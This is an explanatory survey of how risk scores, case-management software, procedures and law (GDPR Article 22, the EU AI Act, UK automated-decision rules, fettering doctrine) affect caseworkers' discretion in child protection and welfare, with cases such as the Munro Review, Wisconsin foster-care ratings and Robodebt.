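The second experiment also tested selective adherence by varying whether the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority. Participants followed a negative prediction more readily when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's group. The effect was the same whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. Even an accurate score could therefore lead to unfair decisions if staff accept its warnings about some groups and question its warnings about others. Judges showed a similar pattern when they overruled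 lenient bail recommendations more often for Black defendants.

The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. They took part soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and had used a discriminatory algorithm to select cases. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the study had no comparable group of officials from before the scandal. Civil servants may instead be more careful than the general public, or better at guessing what such an experiment is about.

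Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested a related idea in *'Just Like I Thought'*, using a mock predictive policing system with Dutch police officers. The officers trusted and followed advice that agreed with their intuition, and explaining the advice made no difference to their trust. The study tested professional hunches rather than ethnic stereotypes, so it was not a direct replication, but its results fit what happened in Douglas County.

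Some of this behaviour is sensible. A caseworker with strong evidence that a child is safe should not abandon it because of one high score from a tool that is often wrong. But staff go wrong when they treat a score's agreement with them as proof. If a team and a score both rely on a family having no record, the score's agreement adds almost nothing, because the team has already counted that fact, yet the team may feel much surer.

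### What an override rate shows

Agencies seldom run experiments, but many record how often staff override a tool. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. Staff could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Spanish police use the VioGén system to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported a violent partner will be attacked again. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, found that officers kept the system's risk level about 95% of the time.

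A low override rate can mean that staff defer to the tool or that they usually agree with it. Critics often cite low rates as proof that human review is a formality, and they may be right, but the rate alone can't establish it. For example, two offices might each override 5% of results. If staff in the first would disagree with the tool in 5% of cases when working alone, they don't defer to it at all. If staff in the second would disagree in 30%, they defer in 25 of every 30 disagreements.

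The rules also affect how many overrides are recorded. Spanish officers may raise a woman's risk level but not lower it, so the records cannot show how often they think it is too high. In Poland, the program relied partly on answers that staff entered after an interview. An adviser could have changed a profile without a recorded override by entering a different answer, as some American caseworkers did with the risk checklist.

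A high override rate doesn't prove that staff judge independently, because they can reject a tool's most obvious mistakes and still let it influence their other decisions. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, an early study found that supervisors overrode about a quarter of the screening tool's default recommendations to investigate. Yet staff decisions as a whole moved closer to the scores after the county introduced the tool.

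An agency that wants to measure deference needs to know what staff would have decided without the score. It could ask them to record a provisional decision before they see the score, then count how often they change their minds and in which direction. Or it could hide the score altogether for a sample of cases. The first method is cheaper, but writing down a decision may make people more reluctant to change it, which could explain what happened in Douglas County.

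### When staff use a score for years

As staff use a risk score repeatedly, they may stop checking it, start ignoring it, or gradually learn when it is reliable. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 dealt with the possibility that people's behaviour changes with use.

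Wang and Baiocchi distinguish four effects. The immediate effect is what happens when a person sees the tool for the first time. The habituation effect is the difference between a long-term user and a first-time user. The global effect is the sum of these two, and compares always having the tool with never having it. The skilling effect compares a person who has used the tool and then loses it with one who never had it.

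Suppose caseworkers who have never had a risk score make the right decision in 70 of 100 cases. When they first use one, they get 76 right. After a year of constant use, they check it less carefully and get 72 right. If the agency then takes the score away, they get 66 right. The immediate effect is 6 more correct decisions, the habituation effect is 4 fewer, and the global effect, which combines the two, is 2 more. The skilling effect, which is the change in how well they decide without a score, is 4 fewer.

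Suppose a trial shows the same caseworkers the score in a random half of their cases, and by the end of the year this has changed their habits as much as constant use would. They would make 72 correct decisions with the score and 66 without it, an apparent benefit of 6. That is three times the real benefit, because caseworkers would do worse in the comparison cases than they did before the tool arrived. The trial would instead understate the benefit if using the score taught caseworkers to read family histories better, because they would also improve in cases where they could not see it.

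Larimer County's trial could have both errors, because the same pool of about 170 workers dealt with families from both groups. Grimon and Mills found similar reductions in harm among children first reported in each of the first three quarters of the trial, but no reduction among those first reported in the last quarter. The effect may have worn off, but those children also had the shortest follow-up, and the score became available for everyone when the trial ended. Workers said in interviews that they had not consciously changed how they handled the comparison cases, though they may not have noticed such a change.

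In the county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, the effect appeared mainly in the first months and then faded. Staff may have lost interest in the score, or they may have learned from it in the morning and applied the lesson in the afternoon, which would also have closed the gap between the two sessions. An agency would want to drop the tool in the first case and keep it in the second, but it cannot tell from the size of the gap alone which has happened.

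Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial design that could separate these explanations. Some people have the tool throughout, some never have it, and others start or stop using it at different times. Comparing a new user with a long-term user in the same month shows the effect of habituation, and comparing someone who has just lost the tool with someone who never had it shows what the former user has learned or forgotten. The design needs many decision-makers, and it assumes that one person's decisions do not depend on whether colleagues have used the tool. That assumption would fail in Larimer County, where team members changed from day to day. An agency there would have to keep the same people together throughout the trial, or assign whole offices to each schedule.

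Even this design would miss the effect of staff turnover if the trial were short. Child protection agencies lose workers quickly, and after several years most of the people at a hotline may never have done the job without a score. If newer staff follow scores more closely, as *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* suggests, the office could become more deferential without any individual changing their habits. A trial in the tool's first year would test mostly people who already knew how to decide without it.

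## What procedures, forms and software do to discretion over time

Child protection offices had deadlines, forms and case-management software long before they had risk scores. These older tools usually leave the decision to staff, but they determine how long staff have to make it, what they must ask and what they must write down. The effects build up over years, so most of the evidence comes from researchers who watched staff at work.

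### England's Integrated Children's System

Councils across England began using the Integrated Children's System in 2007. It was a national software specification that set out the required data, a fixed sequence of steps and standard forms, and several companies built it into their own products. Wastell, White and colleagues (2009), in *The Chiasmus of Design*, describe its effects on 15 teams in five local authorities in England and Wales, where they spent about 240 days. These teams handled new reports about children. They had one day to decide how to respond to each report and seven working days to complete an initial assessment, which included seeing the child. In one office, the software used traffic lights to show how much time was left. In another, senior managers planned to print weekly graphs of the targets met, with tables of individual failures.

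Staff met the deadlines partly by accepting fewer cases. One team leader, who could have 50 new contacts to clear by the end of the day, said the team was looking to close cases, not open them. Teams sent reports back for more information or passed them to another agency. They routinely treated anonymous reports as malicious. They also closed reports about children over 13 because they assumed teenagers had lived with the problem for a long time and were quite resilient. The researchers found files of families who had gone through several initial assessments, each more serious than the last, before their cases went any further.

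Staff also took short cuts with the cases they accepted. A new manager pointed out that a social worker could answer "yes" to the question of whether the child had been seen if a teacher had seen them, because the question didn't specify who. The form was typically ten pages long, with more than 20 boxes for free text. In all five authorities, staff had taken to "front and back-ing", which meant filling in the referral at the front and the decision at the back and leaving out the pages about the child. Each sibling needed a separate record, so one worker wrote about "the children" and used the same account for all of them. The software locked each entry after 24 hours. Staff then needed special permission to correct it, and they seldom bothered for a badly worded note.

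Some workarounds protected children. When seven days was too short to be confident that a child was safe, staff sometimes logged the assessment as complete but kept the case open while they found out more. In the official figures, they would look the same as staff who had stopped too early, because both had met the target.

Wastell and colleagues conclude, in a tone they themselves call polemical, that a system intended to make children safer had increased the potential for error. Their observations are good evidence that staff took risky short cuts, but the researchers did not measure harm to children or compare these teams with similar ones that had no such system. Four of the five sites also received far more reports than they could manage, and an overloaded team with paper files would take short cuts too. *Performing 'initial assessment'* (Broadhurst, Wastell and colleagues, 2010) and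 *When policy o'erleaps itself* (White, Wastell and colleagues, 2010) reach similar conclusions, but the three papers share several authors and a two-year ethnography, so they are not independent evidence.

The researchers mostly blamed the rigid sequence of steps and the complicated forms, and thought that computers had made both harder to evade. A small group of senior civil servants and expert advisers had led the design. Social workers had very little say in it, and their requests for simpler forms often changed nothing.

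### The Munro Review and what followed

In June 2010 the government asked Eileen Munro, a professor of social policy at the London School of Economics, to find out why so many well-meant reforms had failed to improve child protection. *The Munro Review of Child Protection Part One*, published that October, describes how reforms accumulated in response to inquiries. The 1974 inquiry into Maria Colwell's death led to new local committees. The Cleveland inquiry of 1988 contributed to national guidance and formal reviews of serious cases, and the inquiry into Victoria Climbié's death led to statutory safeguarding boards. The first government guidance, in 1974, was seven pages long. The 2010 edition had 390 pages and referred to another 424 pages of supplementary guidance.

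Munro thought that most of these reforms made sense in isolation and that the damage came from their combined effect on the people who had to carry them all out. An inquiry that considers one failure at a time can easily miss this effect. Adding a 20-minute form to prevent a death seems reasonable, but ten such forms take more than three hours per case, and a worker with 20 cases would need about 67 hours to complete them all.

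The assessment deadlines show how a reasonable rule can have a different effect once other rules are added. The government introduced them because some cases were being delayed while children might be in danger. It then made punctuality a performance indicator, which inspectors used to judge councils, and managers became more concerned with finishing assessments on time than with doing them well.

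Munro described the result using the management writer Peter Drucker's distinction between "doing things right" and "doing the right thing". A manager who tries to raise the share of assessments finished on time from 70% to 90% is trying to do things right, while one who asks whether finishing within ten days, the limit by then, is a good measure of help for a particular child is trying to do the right thing. Following the procedure could also feel safer to staff than taking personal responsibility for a judgement that might turn out badly.

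Munro drew on more than 450 submissions, many meetings and evidence gathered for earlier reviews. These show that frustration was widespread, but people who answer a call for evidence may have stronger complaints than their colleagues. Sue White and David Wastell both advised the review, so it was also not independent of the ethnography. Munro wrote that "there was no golden age" before the reforms, each of which had been a response to serious defects.

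*The Munro Review of Child Protection* (Munro, 2011) made 15 recommendations, including that the government remove fixed deadlines for assessments, merge the initial assessment with the longer "core" one, and stop prescribing national forms and approaches to IT. It also recommended that inspectors look at whether children had received effective help, and that each council have a senior manager who still did some frontline work and could report what it was like. Munro warned the government against adopting only a few of these changes, because fewer rules would not improve practice unless staff also became more skilled and agencies learned from their results. But she also argued that if the government kept the rules until staff proved they could manage with fewer, staff would never have the chance to prove it.

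In July 2011 ministers promised "a radical reduction" in central regulation, according to the UK government's *Munro Review of Child Protection* announcement. By then some councils were already trying more flexible assessments, and eight eventually took part in the trials. The Childhood Wellbeing Research Centre's evaluation, *The impact of more flexible assessment practices* (2012), found that six of the eight set their own limits of 35 or 45 working days. Most of the staff interviewed welcomed an upper limit.

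With more time, social workers could visit when it suited the family, go back to a child who had said little, or wait for information from another agency. But simple cases stayed open longer because writing them up was no longer urgent. One professional admitted that having an open case was a good way to avoid being given more work. Some staff spent less time on forms, while others collected more information and then had to record it. The evaluators judged 13 of 22 assessments to be good, but the sample was too small to show whether quality had improved.

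The UK government's *Revised safeguarding guidance for professionals working with children* announced that from April 2013 councils would no longer have to carry out separate initial and core assessments or meet the ten-day deadline, but a limit of 45 working days would remain. The new guidance was 97 pages long, according to CYP Now's *Working Together to Safeguard Children key revisions explained*.

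Social workers still spent most of their time away from families after the guidance was shortened. BASW's *England's children social care review acknowledges impact* reports that a national review in 2022 found that even those in direct practice spent less than a third of their time with families. In 2025, the Department for Education was still looking for ways to reduce unnecessary case recording (*National Workload Action Group Final Report*). The guidance has become more detailed again in places. Barnsley Council's *Working Together to Safeguard Children 2026 summary changes* says that records should show the effect of staff's work, "not just compliance", but also describes stronger and more specific expectations for child protection than in the 2023 edition. National deadlines were evidently only one source of the paperwork. Councils also have their own procedures, and a social worker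 who fears blame after a death has a reason to write everything down whatever the guidance requires.

### Whether discretion shrinks, survives or moves

Academics disagree about how targets, forms and software affect discretion. Some argue that they curtail it. Evans and Harris argued in 2004 that its loss had been exaggerated, because staff have to interpret each new rule and choose between rules that conflict. Others agree with Bovens and Zouridis that discretion moves to the people who design the system.

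The Integrated Children's System partly supports all three views, because each fits different decisions. Social workers lost control over how long an assessment could take and what the record had to cover, while civil servants and their advisers gained it. But social workers still decided whether a neighbour's report sounded malicious, and a manager decided that a teacher's sight of a child would count. It therefore helps to ask who could have made each decision differently. Evans and Harris similarly treat discretion as a matter of degree, neither good nor bad in itself.

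The discretion that staff kept was often a poor substitute for what they had lost. A social worker who can leave eight pages of a form blank, but can't take another week to get to know a frightened child, has some discretion over paperwork but too little over how to help the child. Counting both as "discretion" overstates how much staff have kept.

*Digital Discretion* (Busch and Henriksen, 2018) reviewed 44 articles on how computer systems affect frontline judgement. The literature generally suggested that the systems strengthened ethical and democratic values, such as equal treatment, but weakened professional values and relationships with clients. According to Saxena and Guha, the review also found that workers responded well to digital tools that supported the professional side of their work. Its findings therefore fit curtailment best where a worker applies fixed criteria, and less well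 where the job depends on getting to know someone.

Saxena and Guha cite other research that reaches mixed conclusions. Veale and Brass (2019) found that several digital tools had been added to existing frontline practices without deeply changing how agencies worked, which supports the view that discretion survives. Andersen and colleagues (2020) predict "digital sclerosis", in which procedures become more rigid and staff lose discretion and bargaining power. Giest and Raaphorst (2018) found that where digital tools did not fit an agency's procedures, staff's discretion became harder to see and daily tasks took longer.

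Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers look for discretion. Those who study the software or count recorded overrides will find little of it, while those who watch staff decide what to enter will find much more. Interviews also tend to reveal discretion, because people can describe judgements they never record. Snow interviewed 13 practitioners about three decision tools and classed nine as combining the tool's advice with their own judgement. But practitioners at two of the four sites were not yet using their tool in everyday work, so their answers were partly hypothetical.

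Snow also found that seven of those nine showed signs of bias when they discussed invented cases. In one, the tool rated a boy as low risk, but staff had wrongly dismissed an almost identical case the week before. Several practitioners said the earlier mistake would make them more cautious. Snow regards this as giving too much weight to a vivid memory, though learning from a recent mistake may also be reasonable. Either way, the fact that staff still use their judgement does not show that they use it well.

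Dedyaev makes a stronger claim for the view that discretion moves to designers. He argues that a frontline official could soften a written rule for one person, but that only a redesign can soften a rule once it is in software. This is usually true of the calculation itself, but he overlooks that staff often enter the facts it uses.

### Judgement through the inputs

Saxena and Guha observed 80 meetings and interviewed 20 staff at the Wisconsin child welfare agency with the foster care algorithm. CANS, the assessment behind the algorithm, was originally a way for professionals to share what they knew about a child and plan care. The state had reused the CANS ratings to recommend foster homes and set foster parents' pay, and caseworkers who disagreed with the results changed the ratings.

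Staff changed the ratings for several reasons. One child became severely ill every year around the holidays, and a foster parent had to leave work to provide full-time care. The ratings covered only the previous 30 days, so staff raised them in advance. They also raised ratings because the basic pay was too low to keep good foster parents, and a child who keeps moving between homes may never form a lasting relationship with a carer. If the algorithm recommended a residential centre with no free places, staff changed the ratings until it recommended somewhere that had one, even if it was badly equipped for the child.

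Saxena and Guha call this "repair work", meaning the extra work staff do to get a disrupted process going again. The term fits a caseworker who is trying to keep a child in a stable home, but it fits less well when she gives in to pressure from foster parents. Some foster parents who had received $1,500 for a previous child demanded the same for the next, whatever the child's needs. New caseworkers learned from experienced ones how to raise the payment without attracting attention.

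The changes also made the ratings less useful to everyone else. Some children ended up with services they did not need. Suppose 30 of an agency's 100 foster children need intensive therapy and there are 40 places. With accurate ratings, all 30 can get a place. If caseworkers inflate the ratings of 20 other children to protect their placements, 50 children will appear to qualify. If the agency then picks 40 of them at random, only about 24 of the 30 who need therapy will get it. Each caseworker may have done the best thing for her own case, at the expense of children on other caseloads.

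Different staff also entered different answers, which created the inconsistency that a fixed formula is supposed to prevent. A foster parent's pay could depend on how hard they had bargained or how skilled the caseworker was at adjusting the form. Because the adjusted ratings looked like ordinary ones, officials could not easily tell whether they had a problem with foster care pay or an increase in sick children.

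The study covers a single agency, and only two of its 20 interviewees were frontline case managers. Most were supervisors and consultants. It shows that staff manipulated the ratings and why, but it cannot show how many ratings were false. It fits both the view that discretion survives and the view that it moves, because caseworkers controlled the answers while state officials decided what consequences the answers would have.

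Homeless services in Los Angeles show that an agency can restore discretion without replacing its score. Clients answer 35 questions about their housing history, risks, health and daily life, and receive a score from 0 to 17. Staff once used scores from 8 to 17 to rank people for supportive housing, which combines an affordable home with services such as case management. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025) reports that white clients tended to score higher than others and that the score did not accurately measure vulnerability. The score's creators had repeatedly said it was not meant for matching people to housing.

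The city's homelessness authority revised the questions and began using the score to decide who was eligible, instead of ranking everyone by it. This gave more discretion to the local staff who matched people with homes. For example, if a caseworker reported that an eligible client with a score of 9 faced an urgent danger the questions had missed, staff could choose her over a client with a score of 12, whom a strict ranking would have put first. In July 2024 the authority took over the matching from staff in eight local areas, which moved that discretion to a central office.

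Johnston and colleagues interviewed 13 policymakers and no frontline staff, so their study shows what the policy allowed but not how matchers used it. It also shows that clients can answer questions strategically. Officials withheld some information about the process, partly to stop people from gaming it. If this works, the scores will reflect more honest answers, but clients who don't know how the process works will find it harder to notice and challenge mistakes.

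### Case notes drafted by language models

By 2026, social workers in Britain were using large language models to transcribe their conversations with clients and to draft case notes and assessments. These tools are attractive partly because they might reduce the paperwork that remained after the Munro Review. The Department for Education's *National workload action group* reports on cutting social workers' workload include one on AI in case recording.

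A social worker who reads a draft soon after the meeting can recognise an invented detail, such as the suicidal thoughts that one tool attributed to a client. Omissions are harder to catch. If the draft leaves out that a boy went quiet when his stepfather's name came up, she has to remember it herself. A supervisor who was not at the meeting can check that the draft is clear and consistent but can't tell whether it is true.

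Editing a draft is also a different task from writing one. Munro observed that people expect a tool to make a task easier, but that in practice it always changes the task. A social worker who writes her own assessment has to decide which facts matter and how they fit together. If she starts from a draft, someone or something has already made those decisions, and she has to notice where she disagrees. BASW advises that writing helps staff understand a case, which is a good reason for her to write the analysis herself, even if software records the meeting.

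Drafts written by a language model could hide how little staff know about a family. When staff left out the middle pages of the Integrated Children's System form, anybody who opened the file could see that they had recorded almost nothing about the child. A language model can fill the same pages with smooth sentences based on a short conversation, so the record would look more complete even though nobody had learned more about the family.

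The clearest evidence on how these models frame a case comes from adult care. In *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models in Long-Term Care*, Rickman (2025) took the records of 617 older people from a London council and made a second version of each with the person's gender changed. Language models then summarised both versions, so any consistent difference had to come from the models. Google's Gemma described men's health problems more directly and more often played down women's needs. It might describe a man as having a "complex medical history" and a woman with the same record as managing despite her limitations. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such differences.

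This error is hard to spot because every sentence in both summaries can be accurate. A manager who reads only the summary might still give the man more hours of care. Rickman tested summaries, not decisions, so the study doesn't show that any woman received less help, and newer models may behave differently. Because Gemma and Llama 3 gave different results, a council cannot rely on a test of another product. It can repeat Rickman's test at little expense by changing the gender in its own records and comparing the summaries.

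Language models can also read social workers' notes. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that was worried about keeping some families in its system for too long. They used models to follow each family's progress towards the goals in its service plan, such as a parent learning to control his anger. The models could flag signs of progress or of a case going off course, but they missed patterns that take social work training to recognise, which is where practitioners would most have wanted help.

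Such a tool depends on what staff choose to write. If an agency uses it to decide which cases to close, staff will have a reason to mention the right goals in their notes, much as the Wisconsin caseworkers learned which ratings produced the right payment. If one model drafts the notes and another checks them for progress, the social worker's own observations could have little influence on the notes or the check.

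### Loss of skill

Staff who rely on a procedure or tool for years may become worse at working without it, and new staff may never learn to. Experienced workers might recover the skill with practice, but new ones would need to be taught it.

Very few studies of frontline services have directly measured whether experienced staff lose skills or newcomers fail to develop them. Wastell and colleagues saw hurried habits become normal, especially among newer staff, but did not test anyone's judgement. Munro's view that heavy prescription had hampered social workers in developing their own knowledge is an informed opinion, not a measurement. In Wisconsin, most case managers left within two years and many of their replacements were recent graduates. An agency like that has few experienced staff whose skills could fade, so it should probably worry more about what newcomers fail to learn.

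Some tools may help staff to learn. The same Wisconsin agency developed one called 7ei, in which staff score a case in seven areas, including the effect of past trauma and the strength of a child's relationships. A fall in a score leads to a consultation with a clinical supervisor, not an automatic decision. Experienced colleagues discuss the scores with caseworkers in regular meetings, and supervisors said this kept staff thinking about why a child was behaving badly. Saxena and Guha report better outcomes for families. However, the agency had also paid for extensive training and extra supervision, which may explain most of the improvement.

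The best-known measurement comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that introduced AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

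The fall is large enough to take seriously, and one explanation is that doctors who had grown used to the AI searched less carefully without it. But this was not a randomised comparison of doctors who had and had not used AI, and other things changed at the same time. The centres carried out 1,382 examinations in the later period, including those with AI, up from 795 in the earlier one, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with the AI's help, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower share than before it arrived. They may have become less attentive in general, or the patients or working conditions may have been different.

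The size of this effect should not be applied to social work, because doctors can examine a suspicious growth in a laboratory, but no equivalent test shows whether a family needed a visit. Agencies could still measure parts of the job that have a checkable answer. For example, every six months they could give staff a long case file without the usual summary or score, and count how many of the important facts they find. Starting before a new tool arrives, and including some offices that do not get it, would help separate the tool's effect from changes in workload and staff.

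## What the law requires, and who answers for the decision

Staff who have lost the habit of deciding without a tool may still have a legal duty to decide. When a statute gives an official a choice, a court can strike down a decision if the official did not actually exercise that choice, even if the tool's score was accurate. But if the statute fixes the result, an override would break the law.

### "May" and "must"

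When a statute gives an official a choice, the official can adopt a policy for ordinary cases but must stay willing to consider an exception. Courts in England, Australia and other common-law countries call a breach of this duty "fettering" a discretion. The leading English case is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970). The ministry could pay grants towards new equipment, but its policy was to refuse them for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent about £4 million on gas cylinders that cost around £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal. Lord Reid accepted that a ministry handling a great many applications will develop a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, and thought this lawful as long as officials would listen to anyone with something new to say.

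*Green v Daniels* (1977), an Australian case about unemployment benefit, had the opposite outcome. Karen Green left school in Tasmania in 1976 and applied for the benefit, but officials refused because, under their manual, every school leaver was ineligible until the summer holidays ended. The rule was meant to exclude pupils who registered for work in December and then went back to school. Under the statute, however, entitlement depended on whether the applicant was unemployed and had taken reasonable steps to find work. A High Court judge held that officials had to consider whether Green herself met those conditions.

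A policy can be unlawfully rigid even if it is applied consistently. A London coroner handled deaths strictly in order and refused to give any of them priority for religious reasons, although Jewish and Muslim families often need a prompt burial. In 2018 the High Court ruled the policy unlawful, partly because it fettered the coroner's discretion. An agency that wants to hold staff to a rule for the sake of equal treatment therefore needs a statute that allows it, because it cannot create a binding rule simply by adopting a policy.

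The duty requires officials to listen to requests for exceptions, but they need not agree, and someone other than the frontline worker can do the listening. Rochford's housing officers send these requests to a senior colleague, so they can meet the duty without any power to override the policy themselves.

None of this helps where the statute fixes the result. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises unemployed people who miss appointments or fail to apply for jobs. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how the law changed. Until April 2022, if an official found that someone had persistently failed to meet the requirements without a reasonable excuse, the law was that the government "must" reduce or cancel the payment. Parliament then changed "must" to "may". Officials could already judge the excuse, but after the change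 they also had to consider whether a penalty was appropriate. Someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon, for example, might not deserve one.

Under the old wording, an official who thought a penalty unjust could only ask whether "reasonable excuse" was broad enough to cover the case, or argue for changing the law. Assessors working under Australia's aged care rules are in much the same position.

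### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent and, most importantly for public agencies, for decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards.

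The judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023) makes it harder for an agency to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each decision. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), this was the first case in which the court interpreted the article. SCHUFA, a German company, sells credit scores to lenders. One of them refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough account of the method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said that its customers made the actual decisions. The lender did not have that information and could not have explained the score either, so each company could refer her to the other.

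The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself a decision, because the score played "a determining role" in whether the customer got credit. It relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

Public agencies usually calculate and use a score themselves, so they are less able to refer questions about it to another organisation. The test of a determining role could still apply to them, but the CJEU did not set a percentage of decisions that must follow the score. It also did not consider whether lenders deferred to the score or would have reached the same view without it. A tool might play a determining role in one direction only. Swedish caseworkers, for example, accepted most recommendations for independent job search but fewer than half of those for a programme. Jobseekers whom the tool denied a programme would therefore have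 a better argument that it had made the decision.

The European Commission has proposed changes to Article 22. A draft from the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop those changes, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

### Human oversight in the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. A separate article requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services.

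No agency has to comply with Article 14 yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that amendments to the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026. The adopted text (Council of the EU, 2026) applies the rules to the listed uses from 2 December 2027. If a system intended for public authorities is already on the market or in use by that date, its suppliers and users have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless its design changes significantly after the 2027 date. An authority that already scores benefit claimants could therefore continue to do so for more than three years before the oversight rules apply to it.

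The AI Act also leaves out many of the rules that decide people's benefits, because its recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A fixed funding formula would probably fall outside the Act, even if it affected a person's life more than a machine-learned score would.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Leiu's *Automated decision-making* (2026). Most solely automated decisions are now lawful if the organisation tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Restrictions are tighter on decisions that use sensitive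 data such as health records, which would cover most care assessments and much child protection work.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explained the test in draft guidance in March 2026. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
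- have the authority to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic and limits
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

These criteria apply to every decision, so checking a sample is not enough. It is also not enough for a person to have designed the system or entered the data. If an assessor spends two hours in someone's home and fills in a long form, but software then works out the result from the answers, the decision is still solely automated.

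However, the ICO thinks a system may not be making a decision at all if it only applies a simple rule that a person has already set. Its example is a shop's software rejecting a type of payment card. A benefits formula is somewhere between that and a prediction about a person, and the ICO's draft does not define the point at which applying a rule becomes making a decision.

The guidance was still a draft in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The ICO must also produce a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account. Ministers can change the test more directly, because the Act lets them make regulations, with Parliament's approval, specifying which cases do or do not count as meaningful involvement.

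### A worker who nearly always agrees

Suppose a benefits officer accepts 990 of the 1,000 recommendations she sees in a 35-hour week. She has about two minutes for each.

Her rate of agreement may suggest a breach of the rule against fettering, but it doesn't prove one. She may lawfully agree 990 times if she considers what claimants tell her and knows she can depart from the recommendation. If she believes she has to follow it, or her manager has told her always to do so, the decisions are open to challenge.

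In the EU, agreeing with the score 99% of the time could be a problem, since it suggests that the score plays a determining role. If it does, the agency would need a law that authorises automated decisions of this kind, with safeguards. Article 14, once it applies, sets no limit on how often she may agree. The supplier would have to make it possible for her to disagree, and her employer would have to train her and give her the authority to do so.

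The British test depends on what the officer did in each case. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, from a report on recruitment, describes a manager whose software grades applicants red, amber or green. The manager looks at the green applications but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. By the same reasoning, an officer who reads every file passes the test even if she agrees with the system 99% of the time. An officer who agrees 90% of the time but reads only half the files fails it for the half she did not read. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) records similar earlier advice from the ICO that reviewers should not "routinely" apply a system's recommendation.

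The same British Act sets an easier test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an officer could have rejected it, even if that officer never opened the file.

Each of these rules requires either that the officer be free to disagree with the tool or that she really consider the case. None requires her involvement to improve the decisions. An agency could comply fully even if its staff do worse than the tool when they depart from it, as the Swedish caseworkers did.

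### Robodebt

From 2015, the Australian government used a scheme that became known as Robodebt to recover supposed welfare overpayments. It compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency with the annual income in their tax records. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, which the annual figure did not show. If someone did not supply better evidence, the system divided their annual income by 26 and treated the result as their income for every fortnight.

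Suppose a woman earns 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job, goes on benefits and correctly reports no income for the other half. Her annual income is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. Averaging makes it look as if she hid $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing, and the government may demand some of her benefits back.

Staff had previously looked into such mismatches and could ask an employer for payslips. Robodebt removed most of that work and left people to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with records that were years old. In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no proper basis for a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato. It later agreed to repay hundreds of thousands of other people.

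A Royal Commission reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, but the 2015 proposal to Cabinet left out their warning. The Commission, as quoted by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, also thought that removing the human element was "a key factor in the harm it did".

Human checks would have reduced the harm, because an official who telephoned an employer would have found out when the woman was working. But staff instructed to average the income would have produced the same unlawful debts, only more slowly. A power to waive individual debts would have helped some people, but the only full remedy was for the government to stop averaging.

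### Australia's missing discretion

Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, officials were involved in cancelling jobseekers' payments, but nobody made the choice that the law required. When a jobseeker reached the last stage of the penalty system, an official at Services Australia, the benefits agency, considered whether the jobseeker had a reasonable excuse. If the official decided there was none and recorded the failure, the software cancelled the payment at once. This was lawful until the 2022 amendment. Afterwards, the software still cancelled payments automatically, and officials did not consider whether cancellation was appropriate.

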